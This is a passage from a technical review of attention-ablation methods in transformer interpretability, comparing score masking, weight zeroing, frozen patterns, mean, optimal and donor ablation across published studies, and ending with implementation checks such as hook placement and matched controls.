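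They started with layer 1 and donors that shared $N$ and $B$ but had a different $D$. The models then gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and the original answer in 25.11%. The share of donor answers varied considerably across the three models, at 81%, 79% and 43%. Layer 1 looks more important here than it did under masking. When layers 0 and 1 supply nothing, later layers supply enough for the models to answer correctly 73% of the time. When layer 1 supplies the wrong $D$, later layers still supply the right one, but the models usually give the donor's answer.

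The decisive experiment replaced the vectors in all ten layers with those from donors that differed from the source in only one respect. Every donor had a different answer from the source, so any transfer would be visible.

| What differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient is present at the $D$ token, but the output positions use only $D$ itself from that token. If they had used the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer. A separate search masked connections and kept those whose removal lowered accuracy. It also found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output along mostly separate routes.

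Darade and Thorat limit their claim to this route. The output positions may still compute something like the quotient after they receive the three inputs. The task is also unusually well suited to this experiment, because prompts line up token by token and one number is easy to change without changing anything else.

### Freezing the attention pattern

Removing a head or an edge changes both the content that later heads copy and where those heads attend, because their queries and keys depend on the same residual stream. Freezing the attention patterns separates these effects. The researcher stores all the attention weights from a run of the unmodified model, then removes the head or edge in a second run that uses the stored weights. The second run recomputes values and feedforward outputs as usual. The remaining change in the output is the effect through content, and the difference between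 this change and the one from an ordinary ablation is the part that depends on later attention changing.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads while keeping attention patterns frozen, a method they call pattern-preserving ablation, to find which heads enable in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With its pattern fixed, a head is a linear function of its input, so in a model with only attention layers, ablating a head is equivalent to subtracting from the output every term that contains it, apart from a final rescaling. Feedforward blocks break this equivalence because they aren't linear. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

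Frozen patterns would hide the previous-token head's main effect, though, which is to help the induction head find the right place. If a researcher removes the previous-token head but forces the induction head to use its stored attention weights, the induction head still attends to "Dursley" and copies it. The previous-token head then appears unimportant, even though the model needed it to find the name. The windowed experiments of Zhou and colleagues also froze the last position's attention in the other layers, so they would miss any middle-layer attention that matters only because it changes where later layers attend.

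Freezing attention patterns can also reduce self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a word in the text when earlier layers predict it will be repeated. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score. On the Mary-and-John task, the researchers ablated the three main heads that supply the name. Two suppressing heads then had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. Suppressing heads attend to a word because the model is predicting it. With frozen patterns, they would keep attending to the name after the ablation, so much of this compensation should disappear.

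A frozen run is also unnatural, because it combines attention weights from one run with values from another, and the model might never produce the two together.

### Keeping only what a hypothesis describes

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of one suppressing head's behaviour their account explains. They removed everything from the head except what the account describes. A head reads through its queries and keys and writes through its values and output matrix, so they made two ablations, which they could apply separately or together.

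The output-value ablation restricts what the head writes. For each source token, it keeps only the component of the contribution along that token's unembedding vector (the direction that determines the token's logit), and only if this component lowers the logit. For example, the contribution from "love" can then only suppress "love".

The query-key ablation keeps the head's contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the query position, and replaces the rest with averages. It is a mean ablation of most of the head's attention edges and, despite its name, doesn't edit queries or keys.

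They compared each result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from normal. On ordinary web text, the query-key ablation preserved 95.2% of the effect, the output-value ablation 81.1%, and both together 76.9%. The rule for which tokens matter therefore loses little of the effect, and most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes.

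The 76.9% figure makes the result look more complete than it is, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small. The remaining 23.1% therefore corresponds to a disturbance about half as large as the one from ablating the head entirely.

### Choosing the replacement

All averages depend on a reference dataset. If every prompt in it has the form "When Mary and John went to the store", with different names, the average activation still encodes the sentence template. Mean ablation then removes the information about which names occur but keeps the information that the sentence is about two people and a gift. Using an average over web text removes much of that information too, so the measured effect will usually be larger. Mean attention patterns also require each position to play the same role in every prompt.

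Donors must match even more closely, because the replaced token needs a counterpart in the other prompt. The result also depends on the donor. If source and donor share a piece of information, replacing one with the other can't reveal whether the model uses it. If Darade and Thorat had tried only donors with a different $N$, they would have found no effect and might have concluded that the route didn't matter.

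Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, remove one arbitrary choice by computing the replacement. For an activation $A$, they look for the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f_{A \leftarrow c}(x))\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $f_{A \leftarrow c}$ is the model with $A$ set to $c$. Any constant is the same for every prompt, so none of them carries information about the prompt at hand. If zeros or the mean cause more loss than $c^*$, the excess comes from an unsuitable value. For example, suppose that an activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half, and later layers produce nonsense for anything in between. The mean of 5 ruins every prompt, but a constant of 0 or 10 ruins at most half of them. To apply this to an attention edge, a researcher could optimise a vector to stand in for $v_j$.

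Optimal ablation still needs a dataset and a separate optimisation for each component or set of edges tested. The constant can also bias the model's output. If 70% of the answers in the dataset are "yes", the best constant may simply make "yes" more likely, which would make the removed information seem less important than it was.

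## How far conclusions depend on the method

A formula gives the difference between score masking and weight zeroing inside one head, but none predicts how much of that difference remains after the later layers. Only experiments can therefore show whether the other method would have changed a conclusion, and few studies have run both methods on the same edges.

Two methods can agree on the sign of an effect (whether a cut harms or helps the model), the order of importance of a set of edges, the layers where an effect occurs, or the effect's approximate size. Agreement on size is the strictest. How much agreement is needed depends on the claim. Geva and colleagues' conclusion that the last position receives the relation before the subject requires agreement on layers. A claim that a cut lowers a model's accuracy by twelve points requires agreement on size.

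### Three interventions on one sink

Zheng and colleagues made an unusually full comparison in their robot model, π0.5. The model plans 50 movements at once by refining random noise in ten steps, and the robot carries out the first five before the model plans again. In layer 1, the sink-like BOS token receives 78% of the attention, but its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for words.

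They masked the scores of BOS, zeroed its value vector, or replaced that vector with one from a different situation. To measure the effect on the plan, they computed the root-mean-square difference between the plans with and without the intervention in 15 starting situations, keeping the images and random noise fixed. To measure the effect on behaviour, they had the robot attempt five simulated tasks, such as closing a fridge, 50 times each.

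| Intervention on BOS | Median change in the plan | Successes out of 250 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | – |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Replacement | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

For scale, two unmodified runs that start from different noise produce plans about 0.33 apart. Value zeroing moved the plan more than six times as far as masking did, and further in all 15 situations. A separate sample of 24 runs gave almost the same figures. In that sample, masking hardly changed how much the 50 planned movements differed from one another, while value zeroing increased their differences by 38%.

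Masking and value zeroing change success in the same direction. But a researcher who used only masking would conclude that the robot does about as well without BOS, while one who used only value zeroing would conclude that the BOS value makes the robot less successful.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Masking changed the outcome of 43 episodes and value zeroing changed the outcome of 67, so their results can differ in at most 110 episodes. Even if they differed in all 110, a gap of 24 successes would have a p-value of about 0.03. The size of the gap is still uncertain, because the second run, in which value zeroing gained only 6.0 points, didn't include masking.

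Replacement had almost no effect, which suggests that the BOS value is nearly the same in every situation. Zheng and colleagues describe it as an approximately shared bias, meaning that the model depends on the vector being present but not on its small differences between situations. This explains why zeroing changes the plan and replacement doesn't, but not why masking changes the plan so little, since masking also removes the shared vector.

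They tested whether masking changes the final plan less because it shifts attention to the other tokens, whose extra content might happen to recreate what BOS had supplied. If so, masking should barely change the output of the attention layer. They calculated the immediate change in this output for both methods, with the queries, keys and values fixed at their normal values. The average length of the change was 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for value zeroing, so masking disturbed the layer nearly twice as much even though it changed the final plan far less.

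This calculation left out queries with more than 99.99% of their attention on BOS in any head, because renormalising the tiny remainder is numerically unstable. This excluded only 2.8% of queries overall but about half of those in layer 1. Including them would probably have widened the gap, because larger values would have replaced the tiny BOS value in that layer.

Zheng and colleagues do not explain why the larger disturbance of the attention output came with the smaller effect on the plan. One possibility is that the direction of a change matters more than its length. Masking might restore the part of the BOS contribution that later layers depend on while adding a larger part that they do not use. Whatever the reason, the result limits the use of the rule for deciding whether renormalising disturbs a head less than plain deletion, because the rule concerns the head's output rather than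 the effect on the plan.

Masking a sink can affect the final result more than zeroing its value, as it did in Fesser and colleagues' vision transformers. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in image generators, either subtracting 10 from the scores of sink tokens, which divides their odds by about 22,000, or zeroing their values.

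### Agreement that holds only for the total

The two methods seem to agree for the first and last of the 50 planned movements, with 121 successes after masking and 120 after value zeroing, compared with 113 without intervention.

Neither method has a detectable effect on the success rate, but this doesn't show that their effects on the model are equally large. Value zeroing changed the five movements that the robot carries out about twice as much as masking did (0.021 compared with 0.011). This difference doesn't affect the success rate if a slightly different movement still closes the fridge. The individual episodes also changed more than the totals. Masking turned 14 successes into failures and 22 failures into successes, while value zeroing turned 21 successes into failures and 28 failures into successes. Some of these reversals are noise, since even two runs of the unmodified model disagree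 on 7–11% of episodes because the GPU doesn't always add numbers in the same order.

Replacing the content of the first and last tokens had the opposite effect from removing it. Zheng and colleagues kept the length of each value vector but took its direction from another run of the same task. Success fell by 3.2 to 7.2 points across three such donor runs, although only one of the three drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Wrong content can therefore lower success even when removing the content does not. The same replacement lowered success by 25 to 28 points when applied to two tokens near the start of the plan, both of which the robot carries out. Zheng and colleagues didn't mask or zero those two tokens, so it is unknown whether deletion would also show that they matter more than the first and last.

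Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that replacing whole attention patterns with equal weights or with an average led to similar conclusions in small models trained on parentheses and questions. In the robot model, the two methods led to opposite conclusions. Zheng and colleagues replaced the attention among the planned movements, in every layer, with either equal weights or an average profile, estimated on other tasks, that depends only on the distance between two movements. On three tasks, the robot succeeded 58 times out of 150 normally, 64 times with the average profile, and 6 times with equal weights.

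A researcher who tried only equal weights would conclude that the model needs its attention pattern. The average profile shows that, on these tasks, the model needs only a general tendency to attend by distance. The profile worked less well on two other tasks, where successes out of 50 fell from 23 to 14 on one and from 34 to 21 on the other.

These results all come from one version of one model. Its movement tokens attend in both directions, unlike the tokens of a GPT-style language model.

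### How many tokens a language model needs

Mudarisov and colleagues compared removing attention connections before and after the softmax in language models, using a much larger cut. For every query, in every head and layer, they kept only the $N$ keys with the highest attention weights. In the main version, they set all other weights to zero. In a control version, they also renormalised the weights they kept, which is equivalent to masking the scores before the softmax. They looked for the smallest $N$ that kept average prediction loss on web text within 5% or 10% of normal. They tested nine models with zeroing alone and three of those with renormalisation as well.

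| Model | 5%, zeroed | 5%, renormalised | 10%, zeroed | 10%, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 206 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Gemma seems to use far more of its context than the other two models with zeroing, but with renormalisation it needs about as few tokens as Mistral and fewer than Qwen. The method therefore changes the ranking of the models as well as the numbers. Mudarisov and colleagues couldn't verify that the two versions used exactly the same passages, so small differences in the table mean little, but a different selection of web text is unlikely to explain a fall from 226 to 7.

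The numbers differ because zeroing requires the retained tokens to preserve the size of the head's output as well as its content. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens with identical value vectors. Any one of them carries all the information, so one is enough with renormalisation. Zeroing keeps the original weights, so one token gives an output a thousandth of the normal size, and the head needs 950 tokens to reach 95% of it. The count under zeroing therefore depends partly on how thinly the head spreads its attention. Mudarisov and colleagues use a similar idealised example with identical values to show that the count can grow with the length of the text even when the added text contains no distinct information.

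A few heads may account for much of Gemma's high count. Limiting only Gemma's first layer to 128 tokens per query raised the loss by 70.9%, and limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1%, on a smaller sample. A single limit applied to every head has to be high enough for the most sensitive ones, so 226 is weak evidence of how many tokens a typical head needs. The larger Gemma-2-9B needed only 12 tokens with zeroing, so the high count isn't common to the whole Gemma family.

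Renormalising doesn't always lower the number of tokens needed. The researchers also ranked tokens by attention weight times the length of the value vector. With this ranking and the 10% tolerance, Mistral needed 9 tokens with zeroing and 11 with renormalisation.

The method also affected a conclusion about distracting text. In a question-answering test, the researchers kept one supporting fact fixed and increased the irrelevant text around it to about 4,000 tokens. They looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the loss on the right answer, one of six candidates, within 0.10 nats of normal (nats measure loss computed with the natural logarithm).

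| Model | Zeroed: no added text → 4,000 tokens | Renormalised: no added text → 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64 → 760 | 32 → 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 → 64 | 16 → 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 → more than 256 | 8 → 16 |

Extra text seems to make the models depend on many more tokens under zeroing, but most of that growth disappears with renormalisation. A plausible reason is that irrelevant text takes attention away from the retained tokens, and renormalising restores it. The result also depends on the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.20 nats, Gemma's token count under renormalisation rose from 8 to 32. The models also answered less well when more text surrounded the fact, so at 4,000 tokens the retained set only had to preserve weaker performance.

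These cuts remove most of the model's edges at once, so the two methods' results should differ more than they would if the cuts removed only a few edges with small weights.

### What is missing for language circuits

A limited literature search found no study that ran both score masking and weight zeroing on the same edges of a standard language-model circuit, such as the one for the Mary-and-John task. Zhang and Zhang compared masking with swapping two weights and found effects of different sizes, but they studied object detectors. The evidence for language circuits is indirect and comes from studies that compared ways of ablating whole heads or circuit edges. The softmax isn't at issue in those studies, but researchers face a similar choice between deleting, averaging and replacing.

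### Scores for a known circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers check that a circuit accounts for a behaviour. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. On the Mary-and-John task, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}}$$

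The original study of this circuit reported 87%. Its authors described the circuit as a set of circuit edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating circuit edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. At the positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit on its own preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
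- Replacing activations with values from a different prompt, instead of averages, lowered the score. The difference was statistically clear for heads but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered it.
- Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than dividing one average by the other.
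- Using more prompts for the average activations steadily raised the score.

The 87% score depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. A score far above 100% would have given the original researchers much less confidence in the circuit, and Miller and colleagues suggest that it might have led them to include other edges. Scores also vary widely around the average, with some prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model hardly prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero.

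Results for two other circuits are similarly sensitive to the method. One of these circuits helps a model name an athlete's sport. Replacing the activations outside that circuit with values from another athlete's prompt, instead of with averages, reduced accuracy to zero, presumably because those values push the model towards the wrong sport.

These tests give limited evidence about attention edges because they replace nearly everything outside the circuit at once, whereas a typical knockout cuts one token's edges to a few others. The replacement values can affect the result more when the ablation is larger.

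### When each method gives a different correct circuit

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program instead of training, so they knew for certain how it worked. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One head needs each token's position, which it gets through a circuit edge from the input.

Whether an edge appears necessary can depend on how a researcher removes it. Suppose an edge carries information about token positions, which are the same in every prompt. If the researcher replaces the edge's activation with its value from another prompt, the position information remains, the model still works, and the edge appears unnecessary. If the researcher sets the activation to zero, the position information is lost and the edge appears necessary. Both results are valid, because replacement tests whether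 the model depends on the information that varies between prompts, while zeroing tests whether it depends on the edge at all.

This explained a disappointing result from Conmy and colleagues, who had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on programs of this kind. Their reference circuits contained the edges that are necessary under zeroing, but their search methods used or approximated replacement. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match replacement and adjusted two of the methods to work with edges instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

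Zeroing the weight of an attention edge removes even the content that is the same in every prompt, whereas substituting a value vector from a donor prompt preserves that content. The BOS token in the robot model behaves like the position edge. Its content hardly varies between prompts, so replacing it has no effect, but zeroing it changes the plan considerably.

### Zeros or averages for a whole head

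Other comparisons of zeros and averages show some agreement on ranking but less on size. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well when the researchers replaced everything else with zeros rather than averages.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated a comparison of several ways to select attention heads, this time replacing the removed heads with zeros instead of averages. Removing the heads chosen by its circuit method still did the most damage on average in two Llama models. Scores for how well the selected heads perform on their own were less stable. In the larger model, heads chosen by another method scored highest on several languages, although removing them did much less damage.

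An informal, unreviewed experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives a more worrying example. The experimenter used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs a second time. To find which head in layer 12 drives this feature, they ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token.

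| Head | Change in the feature after zeroing | Change after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zeroing suggests a simple circuit in which head 3 activates the feature. Mean ablation does not support this, and it reverses the sign of the effect for three of the four heads. The two methods can also give similar results. Ablating head 6 with either method reduced the activation of another feature, which responds to repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

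The experimenter warns that the result covers one model and one layer, and that the effect sizes come from a single run and need replication. The experimenter did not test replacement with values from other prompts. The small effects of mean ablation could also arise because several heads each contribute a little, or because any one of several heads is enough on its own.

The averages used for mean ablation came from the test sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 writes a similar "this is a repeat" signal each time, its average output may contain part of that signal, which mean ablation would then preserve. Using an average over ordinary text would remove more of the signal and might give a third result. The experiment shows that the two methods can differ on the sign of an effect, but it doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant to the feature.

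### Full ablation or frozen patterns

One comparison found little difference between methods. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied how well language models' predictions account for the time people take to read each word. This fit improves early in training and then often gets worse. To test whether specialised heads cause the decline, they ablated heads one at a time and measured whether the fit improved.

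They ablated each head twice, once letting later attention change in response (full ablation) and once with attention patterns frozen. They report that the results were similar but give no figures for the comparison, and they use the frozen-pattern version in the rest of the paper.

Part of this agreement follows from the design. The two ablations are identical in a one-layer model, which they included, because there is no later attention to freeze. The same is true of every head in the last layer of a deeper model. Their conclusions also depend on correlations across heads, for example between how strongly a head continues repeated sequences and how much removing it affects the fit. Such a correlation can stay about the same even if the result for an individual head changes a lot.

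The methods aren't interchangeable for a circuit in which one head directs another's attention, even if their correlations across all heads are similar, because freezing attention patterns hides the first head's contribution.

### Rankings and layers

The formulas for a single head also show when masking and weight zeroing should rank edges differently. For an edge with weight $a$ and content $u$, masking changes the head's output $o$ by $\frac{a}{1-a}(o-u)$, and weight zeroing changes it by $-au$. For a given weight, zeroing ranks a token by how far its content is from zero, while masking ranks it by how far its content is from the head's current output. If that output is close to zero, the two rankings are similar, except that masking gives extra importance to tokens with large weights. If the output is large, masking ranks a sink higher than zeroing does, and ranks a token whose content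 resembles the output lower. A researcher can calculate both rankings for two heads or two prompts from a normal run, but, as the robot experiment shows, they may not match the ranking by effect on the final output.

For the same reason, the choice of method could affect which layer an effect appears in. Suppose a query gives a name 30% of its attention in each of two layers, and the name has a value of 2 in both. In the first layer, the rest of the attention goes to a sink with a value of zero. In the second, it goes to other mentions of the name, which also have a value of 2. Weight zeroing lowers the output by 0.6 in each layer, so the layers look equally important. Masking lowers it by 0.6 in the first layer and has no effect in the second, so only the first looks important.

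In published results, changing the method has affected the measured size of an effect more than the layers where it appears, though none of the following comparisons tests masking directly against weight zeroing. Geva and colleagues found that information from the relation moved in earlier layers than information from the subject, whether or not they cut attention to the first position, although the drops differed in size. Zhou and colleagues identified the middle layers with both of their methods. Darade and Thorat identified layer 1 of their arithmetic model with both masking and donor vectors, but the two methods gave different estimates of how much depends on that layer.

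## Implementing the ablation and checking the result

Score masking and weight zeroing differ by one line of code. An edit in the wrong place can still produce plausible numbers, so researchers have to check the intervention before interpreting its effect.

### The procedure

A typical experiment runs in this order:

1. Choose the prompts, the metric, the edges to cut and the control edges. Set part of the data aside until these choices are final.
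2. Switch the model to an attention implementation that computes the weights explicitly, and confirm that its outputs match those of the stock version.
3. Run the unmodified model and store its outputs and the weights of the chosen edges.
4. Insert the edit and run the software checks on a few prompts.
5. Cut the test edges and the control edges on the data set aside, with both methods if possible.
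6. Restore what the cut removed and see whether the effect disappears.

The edit sits inside the attention computation of each chosen layer. Here `H` is the set of heads, `i` the query position and `T` the set of key positions to cut:

```
scores = q @ transpose(k) / sqrt(d_h) + causal_mask
if method == "score masking":
    scores[H, i, T] = -infinity
weights = softmax(scores)            # over the keys
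if method == "weight zeroing":
    weights[H, i, T] = 0
heads = weights @ v
output = concatenate(heads) @ W_O
```

Researchers usually insert the ablation code with a hook, a function that the software calls at a chosen point as the model runs. Many libraries allow hooks only on the inputs and outputs of whole modules, but the attention scores and weights are computed inside the attention module. With these libraries, researchers have to replace the attention function itself.

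Indices are easy to get wrong. In candle_mi, an edge "from" 5 "to" 2 means that position 5 attends to position 2, so information flows from 2 to 5. In a GPT-style model, the causal mask already blocks the swapped edge, so cutting it changes nothing. The tool's validation function rejects layers, heads and positions that the model or prompt doesn't have, but it accepts a swapped edge. The function that builds the mask skips positions outside the prompt without warning, so an out-of-range position looks like a null result unless the validation runs first.

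### Masked rows, fused kernels and shared vectors

If score masking removes every key a query can attend to, the softmax returns "not a number" (NaN). The error spreads through the later layers, because NaN multiplied by a weight of zero is still NaN. This can happen by accident in candle_mi, which has an option to cut every edge to one position. Using it on the first position also masks the first token's edge to itself, which is the only edge that token has. Leaving that edge in place avoids the error.

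Some code masks with a large negative number, such as −10,000, instead of minus infinity. This prevents the NaN error that occurs when all of a query's scores are minus infinity, but the cut can then fail without warning. If every permitted connection for a query is cut, adding −10,000 to all their scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, so at full precision the softmax returns roughly the original weights. If the causal mask uses the same number, the query also attends to later tokens.

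Most current models run attention through a fused kernel, a routine that combines the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in one step and never stores the full table of weights. Weight zeroing therefore can't be applied directly. Score masking may still work, since many fused kernels accept an additional mask. For one query `i`, weight zeroing is equivalent to value zeroing, so it can also be done by calling the kernel a second time with the value vectors of `T` set to zero and taking only row `i` from the second result.

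Switching kernels changes the outputs slightly because the two kernels round differently, so a small effect could be due to rounding unless this noise is measured. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures it by running the unedited model with both kernels. In two vision-language models that reasoned for up to 192 tokens, an edit to the attention keys changed the predictions about ten times as much as switching kernels did.

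During text generation, the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes a query only for the newest token. An edit to a cached value therefore affects every later token that reads it, even if the researcher meant to change it for only one query. Cached vectors in later layers also reflect any cut made while the model processed the prompt, so the unmodified run needs its own cache. To remove the connection for generated tokens too, the researcher has to apply the edit at every generation step.

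In many recent models, several query heads share one value head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 value heads, so zeroing one value vector removes it from four heads at once. Scores and weights are separate for each query head, so the other two methods don't have this problem. The sharing can also make control groups unequal. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained selected heads to improve how vision-language models compare two images. Its control heads were spread over more of the groups that share a value head, so they had more trainable parameters than the heads they were supposed to match.

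### Software checks

Khan, P and Shaik (2026) give an unusually complete account of their checks in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model produces the option's score. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often chose by the name. They masked attention edges to find out where it reads the names.

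With the attention function replaced, the model gave the same answer as the stock model on all 48 questions, and the raw scores differed by at most 0.00006. This shows that the new function computes ordinary attention correctly when no connections are cut. With only 48 questions, though, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%.

They also overwrote a layer's activations with its own activations from the same run, and the output did not change (a difference of 0.0). If this self-patch changes the output, the code reads and writes at different places. Finally, they confirmed that each query's attention weights sum to one in every head.

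The last check, that the row sums to one, should fail after weight zeroing. If the removed weight was 0.30, the row should sum to 0.70. If it still sums to one, a later line of code has renormalised the row, and the researcher has in effect run score masking. After value zeroing, the row should still sum to one.

The single-head formulas give a further check. In the first layer with a cut, a head's output under masking should equal its output under zeroing divided by $1-a$, where $a$ is the total attention weight on the removed keys. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) also derives an upper limit of $2aV$ on how much masking can change the head's output, where $V$ bounds the length of the value vectors. A larger change means that the edit altered something else.

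Tolerances are more useful if the researcher sets them in advance. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) called one supplementary test inconclusive because rounding to a lower precision missed their tolerance by about 0.0001.

### An audit of head ablation

Juli Huang's audit, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that a misplaced hook can give very misleading results. It compares two ways of zeroing one head at a time in GPT-2 small. The first, taken from an existing unaudited implementation, hooked the output of the whole attention module and zeroed the block of channels that seemed to belong to the head. By that point, the output matrix has already mixed the layer's 12 heads, so the code removed a little of every head and left most of the tested one in place. The corrected version zeroes the head's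 part of the *input* to the output matrix, where the heads are still separate.

The task was to continue sequences of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3" with the fourth word. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. DistilGPT2, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. The versions disagreed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, about a sixth of the selected heads' effect of 0.412 nats, though Huang calls the two comparable. The lack of correlation is stronger evidence that the versions differ than the size of this disagreement.

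Editing the weights inside each head avoids this error, but the error returns when a researcher replaces or restores a single head's output. Huang's code therefore includes automatic tests that check that the corrected hook zeroes the requested head's slice and leaves every other channel unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

GPT-2 small's accuracy was at or near an extreme on both of Huang's tasks. It answered none of 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, even though its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of only about 44%.

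Huang ranked the heads on half of the copying prompts and tested the top five on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and another 1,000 drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. No set in either group averaged as much as 0.412. Because the audit had already measured every head separately, these controls required no further runs. They compare averages of single ablations, so they don't show the effect of ablating all five heads together.

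The ranking was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on which prompts were chosen, although both halves use the same template. It doesn't show that the intervention was correct, because a misplaced hook could also produce a stable ranking.

The controls also don't show that the five heads are specialised for copying. Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition problems from their effect on copying and compared the difference with that of random heads. The result was suggestive (p = 0.078), but a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance gave p = 0.274. Three of the five heads are in layer 0, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on the output of a head in an earlier layer. They may provide something that many tasks need. A control task that the model can actually do would have tested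 this better than addition.

### Matched control edges and held-out data

A control edge should resemble the tested edge in everything except the information under study. It should have a similar attention weight and be in the same layer, since removing an edge in an early layer affects more of the later computation. Its source token should also be at a similar distance from the query, because a more distant token's content can reach the query through more intermediate positions.

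A simple way to match weights is to sort the candidates into groups. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) did this for heads, replacing each selected head with a random one from the same layer. In a stricter version, the replacement also had to come from the same fifth of heads when ranked by attention to the image. The study first used 20 random draws, but these varied widely, and the smallest p-value 20 draws can give is 1/21, or about 0.05. It therefore repeated two of its tests with 250 draws, which lowered the limit to 0.004. One set of heads beat every control matched for layer and attention but not every control matched for layer alone, so adding a criterion doesn't guarantee a harder test.

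Matching can also show how much of a result attention alone explains. In one of four comparisons in *Seen but Unsaid*, heads matched for attention closed about 40% of the gap between random and selected heads. In the other three, they performed about the same as random heads. Ablating random heads sometimes has a larger effect than ablating selected ones. In a model of gene activity, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that ablating heads whose attention matched known gene regulation had no effect, but ablating random heads did have an effect.

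Khan and colleagues used other edges in the same layers as controls. Their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of questions. Masking the edges from each marker to its option's name in layers 14–17 of 28 lowered this to 16.2%. Masking the marker's edges to the question, the text or the other options changed it by at most 5.9 points. Averaged over the model, 25% of the markers' attention went to the question and 17% to the text, but only 5% to their own option's name. The control edges to the question and text therefore carried more attention than the tested edges, which makes the small effect of masking them more convincing.

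They chose the layers using two sets of answer options and tested them on two others, where the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. They also wrote down twelve predictions before the runs. Nine failed, including the guess that the model reads names in the first third of its layers. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to present a surprising location as the expected one.

Held-out prompts also have to be independent of each other. Floro and Benedetto had 847 pairs of prompts but only 66 cultural items, so they averaged the results within each item before testing for significance. Treating all 847 pairs as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was.

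### Restoring what the cut removed

Shih and colleagues combined a single-edge cut with a control edge and a restoration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the printed text. The model then applied the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases and to the printed state in 20%. This difference of about 60 percentage points is the effect they tried to locate.

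They ablated 38 candidate components one at a time, 32 of them attention edges. Cutting the layer 22 edge that carries the hidden bit to the position that predicts the next state lowered the effect by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Ablating the next-best candidate lowered it by 15%. Cutting a control edge from the visible part of the state to the same position left the effect at about 0.59, and the model still handled unedited states normally. Restoring the layer 22 edge's contribution returned the effect to 0.595. On a second sample, the same cut lowered the effect from 0.525 to −0.050, and restoring the contribution again reversed the drop completely.

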